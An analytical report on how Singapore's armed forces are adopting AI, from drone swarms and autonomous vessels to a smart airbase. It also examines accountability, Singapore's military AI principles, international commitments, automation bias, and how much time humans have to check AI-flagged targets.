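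Marine Technology News' *Singapore Navy Deploys RTsys COMET-MCM AUVs for Mine Warfare* (2026) reports that the Navy has deployed several small underwater vehicles that can scan the seabed with sonar for more than 12 hours. The crew programs the route before launch, and divers or remotely operated vehicles can check what the sonar finds. This modest autonomy suits the job because the seabed has no traffic and the mines don't move.

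In 2018 MINDEF also described four data projects for the Navy. One used engine heat and vibration readings to predict faults in the frigates' diesel generators, and MINDEF projected savings of S$1 million a year. Facial recognition at the gates of Changi Naval Base would save S$160,000 a year. Video analytics would classify vessels on coastal cameras and cut the manpower needed by about 30 per cent. In the fourth project, the Singapore Maritime Crisis Centre worked on suspicious ships and also used past smuggling cases to help the Police Coast Guard choose which boats to inspect.

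The crisis centre's method was already producing leads for other agencies when MINDEF described it. MINDEF does not appear to have published results for the other three, so their savings remain projections. The Navy had not dropped the maintenance idea by 2021, when Koh reported that it would use data analytics to spot faults on the patrol USVs before they caused a breakdown.

### One operator, many drones

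A single drone normally needs a pilot's full attention. DSTA's Robotics Command, Control and Communications system (RC3) lets one person direct a group of drones, ground robots or USVs from one interface. The SAF tested it at Forging Sabre in 2023. Teo's *SAF tests robodogs, drone swarms at US exercise* reports that the drones in that version followed preset flight paths, but the controller could take over any of them. At the same exercise, the Air Force tested a more autonomous swarm, with drones that could launch themselves, fly to an area and search it for targets.

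Only some of the new small drones at the 2025 exercise could fly as a swarm. De Souza lists ten Ascent Spirits, which DSTA had fitted with a module for autonomous swarming; four Skydio X10s, which can navigate without GPS; and four Neros Archers, the fastest of the three models. A new Air Force unit, Drone Rapid Operationalisation, Integration and Deployment (DROID), tried out the drones.

A larger mapping swarm, with more than 50 drones, flew at Exercise Wallaby soon afterwards. One operator controlled the formation, and in an hour the software mapped an area 25 times larger than before, according to DSTA's *Accelerating Innovation from Lab to Battlefield* (2025). DSTA doesn't give the size of either area, so it is hard to say how useful the map would be to a brigade on the move. At the exercise, DSTA also tested a "mothership" drone that launches smaller drones in flight.

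In April 2026 the SAF showed RC3 to Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong observes SAF's sense-strike integrated capabilities* (Jong, 2026) describes how one operator controlled a grid of small drones over Mandai Hill Camp, supplying intelligence for a simulated strike by two Apache helicopters. According to DSTA's *Driving Tech Innovations at Speed* (2026), AI and computer vision turn the drones' video into "actionable targets" for rocket artillery, fighter aircraft and helicopters.

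DSTA does not set out the steps in between, but any system of this kind needs roughly four:

1. A trained model finds objects in the video and labels them, for instance as trucks.
2. Software converts each object's place in the picture into a place on the ground, from the drone's position and height and the angle of its camera.
3. It merges sightings of the same object by different drones.
4. A person or a program decides which objects are enemy targets and which to strike first.

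The second step can go wrong even when the model has identified the truck correctly. If a drone is 100 metres up and the truck is 100 metres ahead, a one-degree error in the software's estimate of the camera's angle puts the truck about 3.5 metres from its true position. If the truck is 500 metres ahead, the same angular error puts it more than 40 metres off, which in a city could mean a different building. A good three-dimensional map helps because the software can match the camera image against known walls and roofs.

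Merging detections from different drones correctly matters more as swarms grow. If three drones detect the same truck and the software counts it three times, the SAF may waste two missiles. The software can also merge two trucks into one entry, which leaves a target off the list.

In the SAF's 2021 demonstration, an image analyst carried out the fourth step, confirming the target. Neither Jong nor DSTA mentions who did so in April 2026. The swarm's operator can hardly have done it alone, at least with a swarm as large as the one in Australia, because a person who looked at 50 videos for five seconds each would take more than four minutes to get back to the first. "One operator" therefore refers to the number of people needed to fly the drones. The SAF has not published how many are needed to check what the drones find.

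At Wallaby in 2025, drones sent their information back to the command post for analysis, according to The Star. MINDEF wrote that the DIS would also demonstrate computer vision models integrated "into unmanned platforms" there. If that means the model runs aboard the drone, the drone could send a label and a location instead of constant video. A short message is easier to get through when an enemy is jamming the radio, but an analyst who receives only the message has no picture to check.

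### Autonomy software from Shield AI and Anduril

RC3 directs a group of drones. The Air Force and DSTA are also working with two American companies on software that determines how an aircraft carries out its mission when conditions change.

The work with Shield AI began with an agreement to develop AI for autonomous flight using the company's Hivemind software, Airforce Technology reported. The partners expanded it at the Singapore Airshow in February 2026. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the software can reroute around no-fly zones, avoid threats and respond to unexpected conditions, all "without human intervention". Singapore's engineers get a development kit so they can write and test these behaviours themselves.

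Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, said this puts Singapore on a path to "true sovereign autonomy". The claim has some merit because engineers who write the behaviours can change them without sending the SAF's tactics to a supplier. But they would still be building on an American company's product, and Singapore would presumably depend on that company for updates. The announcement doesn't name the drones or give any flight results.

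The March 2025 partnership with Anduril was more exploratory. It covers teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and uses Anduril's Lattice for Mission Autonomy software. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the partners planned to test it in simulation over the following year. That year has passed, and they do not seem to have announced any simulation results or whether flight tests will follow.

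### Drones in the infantry

The Army is giving drones to ordinary infantry units. In a battalion that the SAF unveiled in October 2026, each rifle company gets two "Steel Net" sections, which specialise in operating surveillance and attack drones, according to AsiaOne's *'Soldiers will always be our most important asset'* (2026). The chief infantry officer, Brigadier-General Fairoz Bin Hassan, said "the logic is always machine-first", meaning that drones should enter dangerous places before soldiers do.

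The new company isn't much smaller, however. It has ten rifle sections of six soldiers instead of nine sections of seven, so their total falls only from 63 to 60, and the drone sections add more soldiers. This is consistent with Fairoz's statement that the aim was capability rather than fewer soldiers.

These drones were still being tested that month. *Drones, 5G battlefield comms take centre stage at SAF’s largest overseas drill* (Wong, 2026) reported that the 5th Battalion, Singapore Infantry Regiment, would test "attack-capable" drones at Exercise Wallaby. Neither report mentions a drone that picks its own targets or describes how much of the flying the software does.

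The Army is also teaching basic drone skills much more widely. Each company of about 250 recruits has 40 drones, and recruits get about six hours of training, while operators of the Navy's patrol USVs train for about three months. Six hours is probably enough to learn to fly a drone that mostly flies itself, but it seems too little to learn when to distrust the information it provides.

### The smart airbase

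The Air Force's plan of March 2018 was the broadest of the three. MINDEF described an airbase where software and robots would inspect aircraft, predict faults, guard the perimeter and assess runway damage. A command post linked to all the base's systems would recommend what to do next. By June 2021, when MINDEF gave its fullest update, some parts had advanced and the Air Force had added others:

| Part | Plan in 2018 | State in June 2021 | Later public evidence |
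|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft inspection | Hangar sensors and ground robots check aircraft | Better defect-detection algorithms; robots on trial | None apparent |
| Fleet maintenance | Software recommends repairs before parts fail | Trials still to come | None apparent |
| Runway damage | Drones assess damage; software ranks repairs | On trial | None apparent |
| Base security | Unmanned patrols, facial recognition, video analytics | Drone patrol trials planned | Ground robot on trial in 2023 |
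| Base command post | Links to all base systems, with recommendations | Recommendations described for runway repair only | None apparent |
| Munitions loader | Not in the plan | Deployment due that year | No confirmation |
| Self-driving transport | Not in the plan | On trial | Unspecified "unmanned vehicles" in 2026 |

The munitions loader came closest to service. It lets one person, rather than three, arm a fighter, and its wheels can move it in any direction, which helps in a cramped hangar. MINDEF mentions data analytics as well as robotics, but the saving in labour seems to come mainly from a better machine. The Air Force has not publicly confirmed that the loader, or any other part in the table, went into regular use.

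The runway project is the clearest example of what AI might add. Pioneer reported that the Air Force began testing drones for it in early 2018. Analytics Insight, a technology website, reported that those tests took place at Tengah Air Base, using drones that carried a camera and a laser scanner and marked each defect's type, location and diameter. MINDEF did not name the base used for the 2021 trials. In those trials, several drones divided the runway among themselves, and if one ran out of battery, the others could take over its share.

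Decision support software then works out which craters to repair first. Suppose a runway is 2,700 metres long, with craters at 600, 1,500 and 2,100 metres, and a fighter needs 1,500 metres to take off. Filling either of the first two craters clears 1,500 metres, but filling the third clears only 1,200. This is easy to work out for three craters, but a computer would be much faster than a person if there were 50 of different sizes, and damaged taxiways as well. The time saved could matter a great deal because Singapore has few runways.

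The plan depends on an accurate list of craters. A missed crater could wreck a fighter at take-off, whereas a false alarm only sends a repair crew on a short trip, so the drones should report anything doubtful, even if that means many false alarms. The Air Force has not published the drones' rate of either error. Realistic tests are also hard to arrange, because air forces are unwilling to bomb working runways to collect training pictures.

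Security is the only part of the original plan with a documented later trial. In 2023 the Air Force was testing an eight-wheeled robot for airbase patrols, according to Rahmat's *Singapore trials new unmanned ground vehicle for airbase patrols*.

In February 2026 the Air Force was upgrading Tengah and Changi air bases with "smart digital capabilities, unmanned vehicles, robust infrastructure and upgraded defence systems", according to GBP's *Focus on Resilience* (2026). The unmanned vehicles may be developed from the self-driving transport in the 2021 trials or from the patrol robot, or they may be new. Air Force personnel also build AI prototypes in a lab at Sembawang Airbase. The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), which launched the lab with the Air Force, says it should help turn ideas into "deployable solutions" faster.

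## How fast to adopt AI, and who answers for it

Singapore's defence officials want the SAF to adopt AI quickly and to keep people responsible for what it does. These aims conflict when the SAF uses AI to save time, because checking the AI's work takes time.

### The case for speed

In February 2025 Ng, then defence minister, said that MINDEF had taken it for granted that armed forces would use AI, and had asked only "how quickly, and how large a role". Zaqy Mohamad (2026) made the argument in more detail in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Zaqy Mohamad*, telling an aerospace conference that drone swarms, hypersonic weapons and electronic warfare leave only seconds to detect, decide and act. He warned that a force without AI risks losing to a faster one. He also argued that small states can no longer count on access to the latest technology while major powers restrict its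 export.

By November 2026 Chan was warning that AI and robotics were advancing faster than militaries could adapt. He said Singapore should look for opportunities to innovate and not "wait and see" how warfare evolves, according to CNA's *Defence technology* (2026).

Ng and Chan discussed how fast the SAF adopts AI, while Zaqy's reference to seconds was about how fast it must decide in battle. An airbase could tomorrow start using software that predicts engine faults, and no one would have to make decisions any faster.

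Zaqy's argument is also much stronger for some tasks than for others. A drone flying at 40 metres a second, detected two kilometres away, arrives in 50 seconds. If 20 come at once, one operator has two and a half seconds for each. Some automation seems unavoidable in that case, especially for a country with so little room to fall back. The helicopter planning system saves about 100 minutes before take-off, so a crew could spend half an hour checking its route and still save about 70 minutes.

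### What officials promise about people

Zaqy Mohamad told a defence conference in Seoul in September 2025 that "autonomous does not mean unaccountable" and that people must still own the consequences (*Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad*, 2025).

Chan went further on 24 June 2026, when he took questions from 25 members of the public. AI can speed up making sense of information, identifying targets and choosing weapons for them, he said, which is close to a description of the CCIS. But people must remain part of every military operation. He warned against trusting technology too much and handing responsibility to an algorithm that nobody understands, according to the Tamil-language newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026). (The Tamil word for "operation" in that report can also mean a single action, which would make this a much stronger promise.)

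In September 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong backed a declaration on AI, together with 19 other national leaders and the head of the European Commission. He wrote then that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). The declaration was about frontier AI models in general, not weapons.

These statements sound alike but promise different things. A person can be accountable without being in control, as a ship's captain is for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep. The SAF could honour Zaqy's promise by punishing an officer after a bad strike, even if that officer had no way to stop it. Heeding Chan's warning about algorithms takes more, because someone has to understand the system before relying on it. Control, in the prime minister's sense, should at least include the ability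 to stop the system.

The ministry's top civil servant has been the most open about how unsettled this is. In *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, Leong (2026) told a symposium in July that AI agents were turning technology from a tool into "an actor in its own right". He asked who is accountable as militaries automate more, and how to design for accountability when agents can carry out "lethal tasks". He answered that machines cannot carry responsibility, so "people and institutions must", and that officials and commanders cannot leave the problem to IT teams.

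Including institutions is sensible, because the officer who clicks "approve" may be less at fault than whoever deployed an untested model. But an institution can take the blame in a way that leaves no individual accountable. Leong did not say how the SAF would divide responsibility between individuals and institutions.

### The four principles of 2021

MINDEF's first written rules for AI in defence were four "preliminary" guiding principles, which Ng (2021) announced in *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*. The announcement was early; *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), a comparison by the Dutch research institute HCSS, places it a year after the Pentagon's five principles and a year before Britain's.

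In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Singapore explained what the four mean:

| Principle | Risk it addresses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | AI behaves in ways nobody planned | A well-defined intended use; developers and users both answer for outcomes |
| Reliable | Errors in the output | Testing to a level that suits the use; consistent output with little unintended bias |
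| Robust | Attackers exploit the system | Design against cyberattacks and attempts to fool the AI; good records of how developers built it |
| Safe | Failure where lives are at stake | Safety for the platform and for the people and equipment around it |

For a model that finds vehicles in drone video, developers would have to state its intended use, such as finding trucks in open country. They would also have to measure how often it is wrong there and check whether an enemy could fool it with a painted sheet. If the SAF then used the model in a city, that would fall outside the stated use, and the earlier test results would be of little use in judging its reliability.

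None of the four principles requires a person to approve a strike. A weapon that picked its own targets could satisfy all four, as Singapore's submission describes them, if its makers had defined its use, tested it well and accepted responsibility for the outcome. International humanitarian law would still apply. The SAF's practice at Forging Sabre, where commanders gave the firing order, is stricter than the principles, but it is easier to change than a written rule would be.

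Suppose a model mistakes a bus for a military truck, an analyst confirms the identification, and a commander picks a strike from the list. Under the "responsible" principle, the developers and both users are all responsible, but nothing published specifies how much checking the analyst must do or what error rate is too high for the developers to accept.

MINDEF doesn't appear to have published any procedure for testing or approving military AI. In its submission, Singapore says the principles "informed" how it develops, tests and deploys such systems, but it names no test, pass mark or approving official. GovInsider reported that DSTA was still working with industry and universities in 2025 on ways to verify and validate autonomous systems. The closest thing to a procedure is the framework that DSTA and the Navy wrote for the patrol boats, but it does not seem to be public.

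MINDEF has a good reason for some of this secrecy, since an enemy who knew the conditions in which a model fails would know when to attack. But that does not explain why MINDEF could not publish who must approve a system, or which changes require a new test. Retesting matters particularly for the CCIS, because RAiD used "AI-assisted tools" for its mid-exercise changes, according to Zaqy's speech in February 2026.

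### International commitments

Singapore has done a good deal to promote international rules on military AI. The main forum is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which held summits in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026). Singapore endorsed the first summit's Call to Action. It co-hosted the second and was one of more than 60 countries to endorse its Blueprint for Action, according to MINDEF's *Dr Ng* (2024). It endorsed the third summit's Pathways to Action. Singapore also backed the US-initiated Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023.

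None of these is a treaty, so none binds Singapore in law. In the Pathways to Action, REAIM (2026), the participants merely "invite" governments and others to act. Some of the invitations are quite specific, though:

- tie each system to the uses for which it has passed tests;
- carry out legal reviews of weapons that use AI;
- keep audit trails and report incidents;
- set clear chains of command, so that individuals are responsible for operations that use AI;
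- train the people who use these systems, and their commanders, in what the systems cannot do.

The document also addresses the gap in Singapore's own principles. It calls for decision support systems to "support, not replace" human judgement, and for the amount of human involvement to reflect factors such as training and fatigue. Because Singapore endorsed the document, a member of Parliament could reasonably ask the minister which of its provisions the SAF has carried out.

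Voluntary texts have an obvious weakness, which is that the countries that matter most can stay out. The list of endorsers in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, and neither the United States nor China is among them. Of the other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), only the Philippines is. (ASEAN's defence ministers did promise accountable and responsible use of AI in a joint statement in February 2025.)

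Chan defends this approach by arguing that waiting for everyone would be worse. He said in Singapore in May 2026 that countries should not let the "lowest common denominator" hold them hostage (The Straits Times, *Chan Chun Sing calls for more partnerships with like-minded countries*). His argument seems right, though limited, since a group of willing states can at least work out what good testing involves. Singapore also favours a UN working group on military AI that is open to all states.

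But Ng conceded in Seoul in 2024 that even well-meaning countries will struggle to achieve safe AI without a global consensus. That is hard to reconcile with the case for speed, because if a rival drops human checks and strikes a minute sooner, Zaqy's warning about slower forces becomes an argument for Singapore to drop its own checks too.

### The time left for checking

Suppose it takes ten minutes to get from spotting a target to firing at it, and an analyst spends one of those minutes confirming that the target is an enemy. If software cuts the other nine minutes to one, the SAF saves eight minutes without shortening the check. Up to this point, speed and human oversight do not conflict. But the check now takes up half the remaining time, so a commander who wants to go faster still will look for a way to shorten it next.

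More targets can also create a backlog for the analyst. If software flags six objects a minute and the analyst needs half a minute for each, the backlog grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 objects are waiting, and the last of them will wait another hour. The SAF could add analysts, which uses up the manpower that AI was meant to save. It could set the software to report only the most likely targets, and miss some real ones. Or the analysts could check each object less carefully, which has no immediate penalty and is hard for anyone else to notice.

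Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, even when there is evidence against it. People may do this without meaning to. The habit is understandable, because someone who has seen the software be right 50 times has good reason to expect it to be right again.

Suppose 5 of every 100 targets the software proposes are wrong, and a careful analyst catches four of them, so one bad target gets through. Engineers then improve the software until only 1 proposal in 100 is wrong, but the analyst, now used to excellent software, stops catching anything, so one bad target still gets through. The better software has made the analyst's job easier without reducing the number of bad targets that get through.

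Officers elsewhere have similar worries. At the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence summit held in Singapore in May 2026, Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria of the Pakistan Army warned that AI could speed up the cycle until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". He said people would then act irrationally and take extreme actions, according to News Times' *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* (2026). He was speaking on a panel about strategic stability, a field in which a hasty decision could lead to war.

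Singapore's best answer to automation bias is probably the one Senior Minister Teo Chee Hean gave in 2019. He argued in *SM Teo Chee Hean at the Singapore Defence Technology Summit* that AI should explain its decisions, especially when the stakes are high, and let the operator override it. He pointed to recent fatal air crashes in which a stall protection system had acted automatically. If the system had shown the pilots what it was doing and given them a simple way to override it, he said, they might have averted the crashes.

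Those pilots needed to overcome the machine but could not work out how. An analyst who sees no reason to use an override has the opposite problem, and providing one does not help. Explanations can help, but only if the analyst has time to read them, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may make that answer more convincing.

The SAF could measure the problem fairly easily. During an exercise, the organisers could slip false targets into the CCIS and count how many the analysts approve, first at a slow pace and then at a fast one. No results of such a test appear to be public. On 20 November 2026, Chan urged commanders to train in two-sided exercises against opponents who think for themselves, according to AsiaOne's *SAF commanders must shoulder greater responsibilities as warfare evolves* (2026). Such exercises would help because a thinking opponent would soon try decoys.

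### Approving an action or supervising a system

A system that needs an officer's approval for each strike waits until the officer gives it, whereas a supervised system continues until the officer stops it. The difference matters most when the officer is overloaded. A distracted officer who must approve each strike causes delays or starts clicking "yes" to clear the queue, while a distracted supervisor provides no oversight and the system keeps going.

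In the SAF, a person must approve the helicopter plans and fire the patrol boats' guns, but operators supervise the boats' steering without approving every turn. This division is sensible because a boat that had to wait for permission to avoid a tanker would be more dangerous. Supervision without step-by-step approval also makes sense for software that examines millions of log entries for signs of a cyberattack, one of the uses of agents that Leong described.

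Guo Jinghua, the DIS's chief information officer, said in an article carried by Singapore Law Watch that high-risk uses of AI need a "man-in-the-loop", while agents that retrieve information or do administrative work need less strict oversight.

Sorting by risk is surely better than one rule for everything, but the risk of a task depends on what people do with the result. Looking up what a building is used for, which sounds like low-risk retrieval, may be the most dangerous step in a mission if the answer comes from a three-year-old record and a commander is deciding whether to bomb the building. Guo added that "there is always human centricity" whatever the use, but that doesn't help the commander decide which retrieved facts to check.

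Outside the military, Lee and Lim, an AI researcher and a technology executive, argued in The Straits Times that the hard part is "drawing the loop in the right place". They added that the people in the loop need the skills and authority to act when it matters.

Authority may be hard to exercise in a conscript army that is moving to smaller, more scattered units, because the person who has to reject a machine's suggestion could be a 20-year-old sergeant with nobody senior nearby. In his speech on 20 November, Chan also told newly graduated specialists that standard procedures must evolve. That is good advice for tactics, but a rule that somebody must take a second look before a strike should probably stay fixed, because a commander in a hurry would want to change it.

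Nicholas Fang, who runs a defence consultancy, argues in *AI will change warfare but people remain core to SAF* (2026) that the SAF must improve relations between "man and machine" as AI changes warfare. Ministers would agree, and Zaqy has said that AI software is "about augmenting, not about replacing humans". But he was discussing productivity, and had earlier told the same audience that warfare was accelerating "beyond human cognitive limits". If that is true of a task, a person can't usefully check each decision, so human judgement has to come earlier, when someone decides where the system may operate, what it may attack and when it must stop.

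### When a warning arrives before anyone understands it

AI could still make a crisis worse even if all these safeguards work. In *AI and Military Decision-Making*, an RSIS commentary, Phua (2026) argues that AI shortens the time needed to detect a threat much more than the time needed to work out what it means. A model can flag an unusual movement of ships in seconds, but camera images don't show whether the intent is an exercise, a show of force or an attack.

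Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion, so they may raise readiness while they are still unsure. The other side sees this and reacts, and the first government then takes that reaction as confirmation of the original warning. This can happen even when both sides act rationally and the AI is accurate.

Phua recalls that in 1983 Soviet warning systems indicated a possible missile attack, and the Soviet Union did not launch a counterattack. Phua is careful to add that such episodes don't show that AI will cause similar crises. They do show the value of time to reassess a warning. Before acting on one from an AI system, Phua would have leaders ask four questions:

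1. Can others see the response?
2. Can leaders reverse it if the assessment changes?
3. Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
4. Does it narrow their options before they know enough?

The questions help distinguish between responses that look equally cautious. If the SAF assigned more analysts to monitor a suspicious fleet, few outsiders would know and it could send the analysts home the next day, whereas the whole region would know within hours if it called up tens of thousands of former conscripts.

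Singapore's officials recognise the danger. Leong spoke of the need to reduce escalation and miscalculation through dialogue and shared norms, and Singapore's submission to the UN names the same risks. Their stronger reply would be that a country with no hinterland may not survive if it takes too long to interpret a warning. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes the greater risk.

Faster detection can also give leaders more time. If AI spots a fleet an hour earlier than an analyst would have, the government has an extra hour to find out what the fleet is doing. Whether it uses the hour that way depends on the procedures it has set beforehand. If those procedures require a visible response to a warning, the government will only respond an hour sooner.
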